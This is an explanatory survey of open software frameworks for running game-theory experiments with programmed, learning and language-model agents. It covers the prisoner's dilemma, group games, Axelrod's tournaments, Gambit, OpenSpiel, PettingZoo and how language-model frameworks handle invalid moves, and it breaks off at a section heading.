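# Open frameworks for running game-theory experiments with many agents and groups

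## What must be specified to run a game as an experiment?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as any situation in which at least one agent can do as well as possible only by anticipating how others will respond. An agent is anything that chooses actions in the game, including a person. Researchers study games by having people play them for points or money. They also run games among artificial agents, which can be fixed programs, learning algorithms or, more recently, language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. An open framework is reusable public code for defining a game, putting agents in it, running it and recording the results.

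The code must specify the players, the actions each can take, and the payoffs, meaning the number of points each player receives for every combination of everyone's actions. It must also specify what each player observes before choosing, the order and number of moves, and who meets whom. Each agent needs a way to choose an action based on what it observes. If a researcher leaves any of this vague, someone else can run what looks like the same game and get a different winner.

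### Tables, trees and repetition

The simplest way to write down a game is the normal form. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark for cooperation among language models, define it by a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each and a payoff function for each, with everyone choosing once and simultaneously. With two players the whole game fits in a table. Here is the prisoner's dilemma with its conventional values, the row player's points first:

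| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player earns more by defecting, whatever the column player does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the column player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the column player defects. The same is true for the column player, so both defect and earn 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. The four payoffs are usually called temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same conflict.

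Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma is also the standard example of a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses a stricter definition, which requires the game to have exactly one Nash equilibrium and exactly one combination of actions that maximises total payoff, with every player earning more from that combination than from the equilibrium.

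In game theory, payoffs express what a player wants, and on one common reading players maximise them by definition. In a simulation, payoffs are numbers that the code awards. A learning algorithm trains on them, a fixed program can ignore them, and a language model reads about them in its instructions and may or may not pursue them. An agent that cooperates in the table above may have misread the game or may be pursuing something other than points, and its score alone is not enough to tell which.

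A table also leaves out the order of moves and what players know about them. The extensive form represents a game as a tree. Players act at the nodes, the branches are their possible actions and the end points give the payoffs. If a player cannot tell which of several nodes it has reached, the analyst joins those nodes into one information set. In chess, both players see every move, so every information set holds a single node, which is called perfect information. Two firms that plan their marketing months apart count as moving simultaneously if neither knows the other's plan, because only their knowledge when choosing matters. Several different trees can reduce to the same table, so a framework that stores only tables cannot express a change in who sees what. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still defect if the second sees the first one's move, but in many games the order of play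 changes the outcome.

Repetition makes a game sequential even if each round is simultaneous, because players can respond to what happened earlier. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the Rand Corporation mathematicians usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma, had two colleagues play it 100 times in a row. When players know which round is last, there is a familiar argument for defecting throughout. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in round 100, so nobody has one in round 99, and so on back to the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that John Nash, commenting on the experiment, distinguished this case from repetition without a fixed end, which he noted can be treated as a game with a fixed chance of stopping after each round.

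In that version, cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and let δ be the chance that another round follows. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting now earns 5 points in this round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is at least one half. Researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more than they would from steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

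### Three games for larger groups

The public goods game extends the dilemma to any number of players. Each player has one unit and either contributes it (cooperates) or keeps it (defects). The code multiplies the contributions by a factor k and shares the product equally among all n players, including those who gave nothing. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, who run it in groups of up to 256, write n_c for the number of cooperators:

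payoff = n_c × k / n, plus 1 for a player who defects

With four players and k = 2, each player earns 2 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. If only one player defects, the other three contributions grow to 6 and everyone receives 1.5. The defector also keeps its own unit, for a total of 2.5.

The dilemma exists only when 1 < k < n. A player who contributes 1 gets back k/n from that contribution, so contributing is a personal loss only if k is less than n. Each player earns k if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does, so contributing helps the group only if k is greater than 1. With n = 2 and k = 1.5, the payoffs are 1.75 for a lone defector, 1.5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0.75 for a lone cooperator, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Laboratory versions usually allow partial contributions. In the traditional version, which *Modeling human reputation-seeking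 behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) takes from Fehr and Gächter's 2000 experiments, four people hold 20 tokens each and k is 1.6, so a contributor gets back 0.4 for each token contributed.

Groups of different sizes are awkward to compare because the share of a contribution that returns to the contributor, k/n, depends on group size. If a researcher raises n from 4 to 256 and leaves k at 2, this share falls from a half to less than a hundredth. Any fall in cooperation could then be due to the larger group or to the stronger temptation not to contribute. In the experiments that *Translucent Players* cites, people cooperated more when the return on a contribution was higher and also when the group was larger, so it seems unwise to change both at once.

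In the collective risk game, contributions count only if there are enough of them. A disaster strikes unless at least m players contribute, and avoiding it is worth b to everyone:

payoff = b if n_c ≥ m and 0 otherwise, plus 1 for a player who defects

The incentives in the collective risk game differ from those in the public goods game in one place. Both games below have four players, with k = 2 in the public goods game and b = 2 and m = 2 in the collective risk game.

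| Others who cooperate | Public goods: cooperate | Public goods: defect | Collective risk: cooperate | Collective risk: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |

In the public goods game, defecting always earns a player half a point more than cooperating. In the collective risk game, cooperating earns more when exactly one other player contributes, because a second contribution averts the disaster. Universal defection is still a Nash equilibrium, but so is any outcome with exactly two contributors. The game therefore does not meet the strict definition of a social dilemma in *Translucent Players*, although researchers routinely call it one. The group also earns more in total with two contributors (10 points) than with four (8 points), so a researcher who recorded only the cooperation rate would rank those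 two outcomes in the wrong order.

*The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (2024) calls the same game a "threshold volunteer's dilemma". Contributors pay a cost, and everyone gets a reward if enough people contribute. With a cost of 1 and a reward of b, every payoff is one point lower than in the formula above, so the incentives are the same.

The common-pool resource game adds a stock, such as a forest, that players harvest round after round. Cooperating means taking a restrained share and defecting means taking twice as much. If S_t is the stock at the start of round t, then

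payoff in round t = S_t / (2n), doubled for a player who defects

Whatever remains after the harvest grows back, up to a ceiling K. In the rule that Willis and colleagues use, a remainder of r becomes r + 2r(1 − r/K). With four players and a full stock of 16, each player takes 2 if all cooperate, and the remaining 8 grow back to 16. If one player defects and takes 4, the remaining 6 grow back to 13.5. If all defect in the first round, they take 4 each and nothing is left to regrow. A single payoff table cannot describe this game because the points at stake depend on what players did before, so the framework has to carry the stock forward from one round to the next.

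### What "group" can mean

Researchers use the word "group" for three different set-ups, and each asks something different of the code.

The games just described put more than two players into a single game, which requires only a payoff rule that accepts n actions at once. Dividing a population into teams or communities requires a membership list and a rule for who meets whom. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* combines multiplayer games with a divided population, and its payoffs depend on how many cooperators and defectors are in a player's group. But a divided population can also play the two-player prisoner's dilemma, with members of rival teams meeting in pairs. Population size and group size are therefore separate settings, so 512 agents may play in groups of four.

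Game theory allows a group to act as one player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a firm and a country among its examples of agents. Two firms playing a prisoner's dilemma would be playing a two-player game, however many agents were in each firm. To simulate such a group, the experimenter has to specify how its members arrive at one action, whether by a vote, a leader's decision or a discussion, and whether the points go to the group or to its members.

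### Axelrod's tournaments and the common referee

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that prescribes an action for every point at which the player might have to act, so a computer program can be a strategy. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a tournament between such programs. Robert Axelrod invited people, mostly experts in game theory, to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and ran them all against one another under the same rules. Each of the 14 entries played 200 moves against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The highest total score went to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, while constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600. Tit-for-tat won again in a second tournament of 63 programs.

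The arrangement worked because every program had the same interface. In the surviving Fortran code of the second tournament, each strategy is a function that receives six numbers on every turn: the opponent's last move, the turn number, both players' running scores, a random number and the player's own last move. It returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. The referee can run a strategy without any other information about it, and entrants can write one without knowing anything about the other entries.

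The remaining settings can change which program wins. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) took the scores of the first tournament and changed only the format, splitting the programs into three pools of five whose winners met in a final. Over all possible splits, tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments and the original runner-up won 30%. When they ranked the same programs by the number of opponents outscored, tit-for-tat came last, since it can never score more than the player it is facing. Whether tit-for-tat is the best strategy therefore depends on the opponents and the rules.

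Checking such a claim requires the code, but the program for Axelrod's first tournament no longer exists. For the second, the strategies survive, but the final version of the program that ran the matches is lost. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the old Fortran running and reconstructed the rest. Axelrod had matched each pair five times but published only four match lengths, so they inferred the fifth, 156 moves, from the reported average. They could not repeat his run exactly without his random seed (the number that determines a program's sequence of random numbers), so they ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. Axelrod's result was the most likely one, but a different seed could well have produced another winner.

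They also found a bug in Danny Champion's entry, which had finished second. The entry counted its opponent's cooperative moves but failed to reset the count between matches. It had to keep its own count because the interface passed along only the last move. With the bug fixed, the entry finished twelfth, though nobody can now tell whether the bug affected the original tournament.

Reusable frameworks are largely a response to problems like these. Axelrod-Python, the open-source library used in the reconstruction, dates from 2015. Its developers describe it in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016). The library keeps the whole history of a match and gives strategies access to it. Separate parts of the code decide who plays whom, play the match and run the tournament, so a researcher can change the pairing rule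 without changing the strategies. The library has built-in options for random errors in moves and uncertain match lengths. Each new strategy must come with an automatic test that it behaves as described.

The library's larger benefit is probably its shared stock of opponents. Researchers had tended to test new strategies against a few rivals they chose themselves, which makes success hard to interpret. The library held about 135 strategies in 2016 and more than 200 a year later, when *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) used them to train new ones. In the 2025 reconstruction, Knight and colleagues entered the original programs in a field of 272. Machine-trained strategies took most of the top places, and the best of the 1980 entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth.

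The library still offers only one game, in which two strategies each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A four-player public goods game, or a game in which a forest shrinks from round to round, needs a more general way to represent play.

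## How do game libraries represent games for programmed and learning agents?

Game libraries more general than Axelrod-Python differ in what they store when a researcher defines a game. Gambit stores the entire game, as a table or a tree, and computes its equilibria. OpenSpiel stores rules that produce one position after another, and agents play through them. PettingZoo standardises the exchange between agents and their environment. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward, the environment is everything outside the agents. The prisoner's dilemma is a good test of all three designs because its players choose simultaneously, while most code runs one step at a time.

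### Storing the whole game

The Gambit Project began at the California Institute of Technology in the mid-1980s, and its software is for analysing games more than for running agents. In Python, the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 takes three lines:

```
row = np.array([[3, 0], [5, 1]])
game = gbt.Game.from_arrays(row, np.transpose(row), title="Prisoner's dilemma")
gbt.nash.lcp_solve(game).equilibria[0]
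```

The first line holds the row player's points, with cooperation listed before defection. Swapping the rows and columns gives the column player's points. Before any agent has played, the last line returns [[0, 1], [0, 1]], meaning each player cooperates with probability 0 and defects with probability 1.

Solving a game is a useful check even for a researcher who only wants to run agents in it. A tutorial in the Gambit Project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026) lists the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in words and then enters different ones in code. In the list, when one player confesses and the other stays silent, the silent player gets 0 and the one who confesses gets −3. The code correctly reverses these two payoffs. With the payoffs in the list, each player would do better by staying silent whatever the other did, so the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

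Game trees take more care to build. The same manual shows how to build a poker game in which Alice and Bob each put $1 in the pot and Alice receives a King or a Queen, which Bob cannot see. Alice folds or bets another dollar. If she bets, Bob folds or calls with a dollar of his own. If he calls, Alice wins with a King and loses with a Queen. Bob's decision appears at two nodes of the tree, one for each card. Because he cannot tell them apart, the user joins them into one information set by adding his move to both nodes in a single command. In equilibrium, Alice always bets with a King and bluffs with a Queen a third of the time. Bob calls two-thirds of the time, and Alice wins a third of a dollar per game on average.

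If the user adds Bob's move to each node in a separate command, Gambit creates two information sets, which in effect lets Bob see the card. Alice no longer gains by bluffing, and her average winnings fall to zero. Both versions are valid games, so Gambit solves either one without an error message.

Gambit has ten methods for finding equilibria, with different guarantees. Because it stores payoffs as exact fractions, some of its methods for two-player games return exact probabilities. One of these can list every extreme point of the set of equilibria, while the widely used Lemke-Howson method can miss some. Several methods return approximate equilibria, and the user sets the most a player could still gain by deviating. One searches from random starting points and may find no equilibrium, even though every finite game has at least one.

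Holding the whole game in memory limits its size. If n players have two actions each, the table has 2ⁿ cells with n payoffs in each, or 10,240 numbers for 10 players and about 21 million for 20. A tree for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma has 4¹⁰ end points, or just over a million, and Gambit cannot hold the 200-round matches of Axelrod's first tournament as a tree. Gambit also reads action-graph games, which take far less space when payoffs depend only on something like the number of contributors.

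### Producing positions on demand

OpenSpiel produces a position only when play reaches it. According to the *open_spiel Documentation* (2026), a Game object holds general facts such as the number of players and the range of scores. A State object represents one point in one play-through. The user's code gets the legal actions from the state and applies one, which moves the state to the next position. An artificial "chance" player deals cards and rolls dice. Mathematically, the game still has a tree, but the computer needs to hold only the current position, so the library can include chess and Go.

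For the prisoner's dilemma, the user passes the same two arrays to the function create_matrix_game, with names for the game and the actions, and then asks for an initial state. Each player can choose 0 (cooperate) or 1 (defect). When both defect, the code applies their choices together as [1, 1], and the game ends with 1 point for each player. An ordinary game tree has no node for a joint move, so *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) extended the extensive form with a special node at which all players act at once.

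Some algorithms accept only turn-based games, so OpenSpiel can also convert simultaneous moves into turns. Lanctot and colleagues explain the conversion with rock-paper-scissors. The first player writes a choice on a piece of paper and puts it face down, the second does the same, and then both reveal their papers. The second player acts later but can't see the first player's choice, so the code groups the three possibilities into one information state, OpenSpiel's term for an information set.

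The library separates information states from observations, which contain less information. An observation might show only the latest round. That is enough for tit-for-tat, but a strategy that counts all earlier defections needs either the full information state or its own running count, like the one in Danny Champion's tournament entry.

OpenSpiel also supplies learning algorithms. One of the simplest is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will earn after taking action a in state s. When the agent receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it revises the estimate:

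Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the weight on later rewards, and the maximum is over the legal actions in s′. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. A single prisoner's dilemma has no later state, so each estimate moves towards the points received. With α = 0.1 and estimates that start at 0, defecting once against a cooperator raises the estimate for defection to 0.5, while cooperating once raises the estimate for cooperation to 0.3.

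The Gambit Project's *Using Gambit with OpenSpiel* trains two Q-learning agents for 30,000 plays of Tiny Hanabi, a cooperative card game. On each turn, the training loop checks which agent is to move, gives that agent its observation, and passes its chosen action back to the game. When a play ends, both agents receive the final result, because the first mover has not yet received the reward for its move. In a test after training, the agents scored 10 points each, and their moves matched an equilibrium that Gambit had computed. The test was only one play of a very small game, and according to the tutorial, such algorithms may or may not converge to an equilibrium.

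OpenSpiel measures distance from equilibrium with NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection has a NashConv of 0, the lowest possible value, and mutual cooperation has a NashConv of 4. A low NashConv therefore does not indicate cooperation.

Users can move games between OpenSpiel and Gambit, with some limits. OpenSpiel can load and play a game tree built in Gambit, but cannot train reinforcement learning agents on it. In the other direction, the Gambit Project notes that some OpenSpiel games fit neither of Gambit's file formats. Many others would be far too large to solve.

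### Agents that take turns

Most reinforcement learning code for several agents uses a different model, the partially observable stochastic game. Each agent receives its own partial view of the game's state. All agents act at once, and their combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state and each agent's reward. In code, the game takes a list of actions and returns lists of observations and rewards.

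In *PettingZoo*, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) argue that both this model and the extensive form are poor bases for software. In chess, code that expects everyone to act at once has to collect a dummy move from the player who is waiting. If agents can die or appear during play, the lists change length, which learning code handles badly. The model also adds together everything an agent earns in a step, which hides where each reward came from. Most importantly, they argue, computers update agents one after another rather than simultaneously, and the order can affect the result without the programmer noticing.

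Terry and colleagues' case against the extensive form is weaker. They call it too complicated for beginners, which is a matter of taste. They also object that its formal definition awards points only at the end of the game, but OpenSpiel has functions for rewards at every step, and they accept that code can work around the definition. Finally, they complain that OpenSpiel does not handle continuous actions, such as steering angles, but acknowledge that this complaint is about one library.

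PettingZoo represents games using a model called the agent-environment cycle. One agent receives an observation and acts, the environment updates, any agent may receive a reward, and the environment determines which agent acts next. This suits turn-based games, including those like Uno in which a card can reverse the order of play. Agents can enter and leave without changing the length of any list.

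Simultaneous games need a workaround. Terry and colleagues prove that every partially observable stochastic game has an equivalent in their model, and the proof doubles as a recipe. Each agent in turn puts its action in a queue that no other agent can observe. Once the queue is full, the environment resolves all the actions together. One step with N agents becomes N + 1 steps. For the prisoner's dilemma, that means three:

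| Step | Who acts | Actions in the queue | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row player defects | Row: defect | None |
| 2 | Column player defects | Row: defect; column: defect | None |
| 3 | Environment looks up the payoffs | Resolved | 1 each |

Programmers usually merge the last two steps, so the column player's action also triggers the payoffs. The row player then receives its payoff the next time the code reads its latest observation and reward.

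The second step is easy to get wrong. If the programmer updates the visible state after the row player's move, the column player sees that move before choosing. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the error might never show up in the scores, because a player who wants only points would defect anyway, but in rock-paper-scissors the second player would win every time.

PettingZoo also has a parallel interface that accepts all agents' actions at once. Terry and colleagues added it for speed in environments with very many agents, but it also suits simultaneous-move games defined by a payoff table better.

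#### Two errors in published environments

Terry and colleagues support their argument with two cases from popular environments. One is from Cleanup, in which agents on a grid collect apples for reward. Apples grow only if agents clean a polluted river by firing a beam, which stops at the first dirty tile it hits.

Suppose two agents fire in the same step at a near tile and a far tile. Agent 1's beam fires first and clears the near tile, so agent 2's beam passes over it and cleans the far tile. If the agents swap numbers but keep their positions and actions, the beam that could have reached the far tile fires first and stops at the near one. The far tile stays dirty, so the same actions clean one tile instead of two only because the code numbers the agents differently. The error had gone unnoticed for years. It matters for research on cooperation because it changes how much an agent achieves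 by cleaning, which is the cooperative act in this game.

Terry and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they write that the agent-environment cycle rules out this whole class of error. If the agents act in turn, agent 2 no longer acts on outdated information, because it sees the river after agent 1 has fired. But agent 1 still fires first, and if both agents still choose to clean, swapping their numbers changes how many tiles they clean. The cycle makes the order of play explicit but doesn't remove the advantage it creates. A researcher who wants simultaneous moves has to queue them, and the environment must then resolve the queue fairly, which is the same problem. Calculating both beams from the same starting grid, or drawing the order at random in each step, would address the bias under either model.

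The other case is Pursuit, in which eight pursuers try to surround 30 randomly moving evaders, and each pursuer that helps with a capture earns 5 points. The original code moved the pursuers, then moved the evaders, and then checked for captures, so a surrounded evader could escape before the check. Swapping two lines of code removed this random element. Agents then earned 22% more reward on average with one learning algorithm and 16% more with another.

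Terry and colleagues say that letting evaders move second was a way to make the game harder, not a bug. Swapping the move order changes which captures count, so part of the improvement may come from an easier game rather than better learning. The result is still good evidence that requiring programmers to assign each reward to a particular move makes the effect of the evaders' move visible, whereas a single combined reward hides it.

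The equivalence proof shows that either model can express any game the other can, so the choice between them depends on which mistakes a programmer is likely to make. Turn-taking by default suits board games and environments where agents come and go, but in one-shot dilemmas it creates a risk that a player will see another's move before choosing its own.

### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

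Cleanup is a sequential social dilemma, a type of grid world that researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017. Agents choose moves such as stepping forward, turning and firing a beam, and no move is labelled "cooperate". An agent cooperates by repeatedly going to the river and cleaning it, which lets apples grow for others to eat, and free-rides by staying in the orchard. The incentives resemble those of a public goods game, but cooperation in Cleanup takes time and skill and comes in degrees.

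Grid worlds are closer than payoff tables to problems such as maintaining a shared irrigation system, where people can see who is working and respond before the season is over, but their results are harder to interpret. An agent that does not contribute in Cleanup may never have discovered that the beam cleans the river, or that a clean river brings apples some time later, whereas in a payoff-table game it has chosen not to contribute. Researchers also have to decide how to measure cooperation, for instance by the number of tiles an agent cleans or the time it spends near the river, and the same agents can rank differently under two reasonable measures. Without a payoff table to inspect, researchers have to check that the game is a social dilemma by running agents that clean and agents that do not, and comparing their rewards.

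Building a new grid world takes a fair amount of programming, and Gelpí, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sorrel* that this keeps many social scientists away. Users must know both Python and Lua to extend Melting Pot, a large suite of social test environments. JaxMARL, a library designed for speed, had nine ready-made environments and no explicit method for adding another. PettingZoo offers a standard way to write new environments, so the case for using Sorrel instead depends on whether Sorrel's structure is more intuitive.

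In Sorrel, an environment contains a world with agents and entities such as walls, trees and food. Entities can change by themselves, as when food grows back or water becomes polluted. Each agent has three replaceable parts. An observation specification sets what the agent can perceive, a model chooses an action, and an action specification sets what the agent can do. A researcher could give half the agents a narrower field of view without changing anything else. The observation can be an image, a grid of codes or plain text for a language model. A person can also control an agent.

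The design suits experiments on how perception or ability affects group behaviour. Gelpí and colleagues do not report testing how long new users take or how much code they need, so it is unclear whether the design is simpler to use. The first release had only two environments, a tutorial game about collecting gems and a version of Cleanup, and supported only grid worlds.

### From agents to populations

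Evolutionary game theory follows the share of a population that uses each strategy, without tracking what any particular agent learns. Its standard model is replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average take a growing share. OpenSpiel includes it:

rate of change of a share = share × (the strategy's average payoff − the population's average payoff)

Suppose 80% of a population cooperates, and members play the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Cooperators average 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points, defectors average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, and the whole population averages 2.76. The cooperators' share therefore changes at a rate of 0.8 × (2.4 − 2.76) = −0.288. The code in the Gambit Project tutorial moves each share by a tenth of its rate at every step, so the first step would take cooperation from 80% to about 77%. Eventually almost everyone defects and the average payoff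 falls towards 1.

The step size can affect the result. In the same tutorial, a population of 30% rock, 30% paper and 40% scissors circles around equal shares without settling there. Under the exact equation, the product of the three shares stays constant, so the population would repeat the same loop forever. Each finite step introduces a numerical error that makes this product slightly smaller, so in a long enough run the loop would widen and one strategy after another would come close to extinction.

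Replicator dynamics also assumes a population so large that luck averages out. EGTtools, a Python library for evolutionary game theory, can model populations of a fixed size as well. A common rule for such populations picks two individuals and has one copy the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

where β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With β = 1 and the average payoffs above, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.86, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.14. Copying sometimes goes in the unprofitable direction, so a small population can lose all its defectors by chance. Axelrod-Python supports a related model, the Moran process, in which strategies that score well in repeated matches leave more copies of themselves.

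Mesa and NetLogo are general tools for agent-based modelling, which researchers also use to study subjects such as traffic and epidemics. NetLogo has its own programming language and a graphical interface, with agents that move over a grid or connect through links. Mesa offers similar building blocks in Python. Neither tool has a built-in representation of a game, so the user writes the payoffs, the matching of players and the rule by which agents change strategy. The user can also combine the game with almost anything else, such as migration, births and deaths, or a changing network. Neither tool calculates whether the payoffs still form a dilemma after these additions, so it seems sensible to solve the base game in Gambit first.

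### What a researcher has to write

The amount of new code depends on which part of the experiment changes.

| Library | A new payoff table | A network of who meets whom | A new learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit | One array per player | No separate setting; the payoffs must reflect it | Code outside the library |
| OpenSpiel | Two arrays for a two-player game | A loop that pairs the agents | A class or function, with no required structure |
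| PettingZoo | An environment that looks up the payoffs | A list of neighbours inside the environment | Code outside the library that returns an action |
| Sorrel | Reward rules for agents and entities | Positions on the grid | A wrapper around the user's own model |
| Axelrod-Python | Four numbers (R, S, T and P) | A list of permitted pairs | A strategy class and its test |

Changing a game's payoff table is easy in nearly every library, but changing its rules takes more work. To add a game such as the shrinking forest to OpenSpiel, Lanctot and colleagues advise copying the source files of a similar game, renaming everything, registering the copy with the build system and the tests, and then replacing the rules. Games in the main library are written in C++, which runs fast but is unfamiliar to many social scientists. A PettingZoo environment is ordinary Python with a few required functions,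 including ones that reset the game, apply an action and report what an agent observes.

Networks are awkward to represent in the game-theory libraries because a payoff table doesn't specify which players are neighbours. It is usually simplest to keep the two-player game as it is and write a separate loop that selects which pairs play it. A PettingZoo environment can store the network and show each agent only its neighbours' past moves. Researchers can also combine libraries by using Shimmy, a package that wraps OpenSpiel games in PettingZoo's interface. Shimmy comes from the Farama Foundation, which also hosts PettingZoo. Farama's *Release Notes* record a 2023 update that made the wrapper fully consistent with that interface.

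### Versions and upkeep

OpenSpiel 1.6.11, dated 5 January 2026 (OpenSpiel, *open_spiel*, 2026), is a staging release for OpenSpiel 2.0 (Google DeepMind, *Releases*). In version 1.6, released in May 2025, the developers marked the interfaces for the Go and Rust programming languages as unmaintained, along with the algorithms that use TensorFlow, a machine-learning library (OpenSpiel, 2025). Most of the learning algorithms in the original 2019 release used TensorFlow, so older experiments may need some rewriting.

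Gambit is changing faster. The Gambit Project's *Install* page lists version 16.7.0, released on 11 July 2026, as the last full release before version 17. The first beta of version 17 came out on 8 September. Version 16.7 no longer lets users refer to players by number, which breaks the opening lines of the prisoner's dilemma tutorial the project published in March. Version 17 removes the commands the tutorial uses to enter payoffs. The three-line version above avoids both problems because it supplies the payoffs as arrays.

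Some updates also fixed wrong answers. Until January 2026, several of Gambit's methods could return incorrect equilibria for trees that award payoffs before the end of the game. Two fixes in early 2024 corrected methods that sometimes returned strategies that were not equilibria. A researcher who relies on an older calculation should find out which version produced it, and can test the result by checking whether any player would gain by deviating.

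## How do frameworks run games with language-model agents?

In the libraries described so far, an agent returns a number, such as 0 for cooperate and 1 for defect. A language model takes and returns text, so a framework has to describe the game in words and turn the model's reply into a move. It also has to work out the result of each move. Most frameworks do this with ordinary code, but Concordia, a library from Google DeepMind, can use another language model.

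### One round, step by step

With a coded referee, a round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has five steps:

1. The code writes a prompt for each player with the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far.
2. It sends each prompt to a language model.
3. It searches each reply for a move.
4. It looks up the payoffs for the two moves.
5. It adds the moves and payoffs to the record, which goes into the next prompts.

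*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source framework of the same name and gives pseudocode for this loop. For each player in turn, the pseudocode writes the prompt, gets the choice, computes the payoff and updates the history. Taken literally, this would put the first player's move into the second player's prompt, which is the error that PettingZoo's hidden queue prevents. The pseudocode is probably a simplification, since working code needs both choices before it can look up a payoff. Anyone rebuilding the loop from it should write both prompts before adding anything to the history.

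A prompt can also contradict the rules of the game. Alympics, a framework from Microsoft Research, includes a game in which five residents of a drought-stricken town bid for water. *ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) prints rules in which the residents need 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units a day, but its template for announcing each day's results lists the same residents' bids as being for 15, 10, 20, 8 and 25 units. If the experiments used the template as printed, every player received wrong figures after every auction. A mistake like this causes no error message, because a language model will usually answer an inconsistent prompt anyway.

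Results can depend on the settings used to query a model, such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. In the first FAIRGAME study, temperature was 0.3 for one model, 0.9 for another and 1.0 for the other two, so differences between the models could partly be due to these settings. The study also requested one model as "mistral-large-latest", a name that refers to whichever version is newest, so the same files may test a different model later. Old settings can also stop working. According to Concordia's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), the library now always uses a temperature of 1.0 for OpenAI models because GPT-5 crashed at any other value.

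Extracting the move is harder when the model also explains its choice. One Alympics player answered that it would bid $150, then mentioned the day's supply of 19 units and its three days without water, so the code had to pick out the bid from the other numbers. In games with secrets, the code also has to keep a player's private reasoning out of the text that other players see.

### When a reply contains no legal move

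*MINDGAMES* (2026) has unusually good data on failed moves. It reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games. Code refereed all four games but handled invalid moves differently in each. The last column gives the share of games in the final stage with at least one recorded error.

| Game | What happens after an invalid move | Games with an error |
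|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (three players, repeated) | The code enters "cooperate" | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops among battlefields) | One retry, then a forfeit | 8.5% |
| Codenames (one-word clues for a teammate) | The game ends at once | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia (finding hidden killers by discussion and vote) | Silent correction of some errors; for others, one retry before a fatal error | 50.3% |

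The zero for the prisoner's dilemma follows from the rule in the middle column. The competition's organisers acknowledge this, but they still rank the game among the two with the most interpretable results. That seems too generous, because the substitute move is the very behaviour that a prisoner's dilemma is supposed to measure. If a share e of replies is invalid and the agent cooperates in a share c of the valid ones, then

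recorded cooperation = e + (1 − e) × c

An agent that cooperates in 20% of its valid replies and produces 10% invalid ones would have a recorded cooperation rate of 28%. The competition's logs keep the original text of invalid replies, so researchers could still count them.

Forfeits create a different problem, because an agent can win when its opponents break the rules. The top-ranked small model in Secret Mafia played 130 games and made errors in 4. At least one opponent made an error in 129 of the 130 games, and opponents' errors ended 61. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12, which left little time for strategy. *MINDGAMES* suggests treating a ranking as a measure of how well an agent survives other agents' failures when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length.

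Some errors came from agents losing track of the game rather than from bad formatting. In Secret Mafia, agents tried 45 times to protect players who were already out. Repeating the current state and a list of legal moves in each prompt should make this less common. Whatever rule a researcher chooses for handling invalid replies, it seems best to record them as a separate outcome and report how often they occur.

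### FAIRGAME: an experiment in two files

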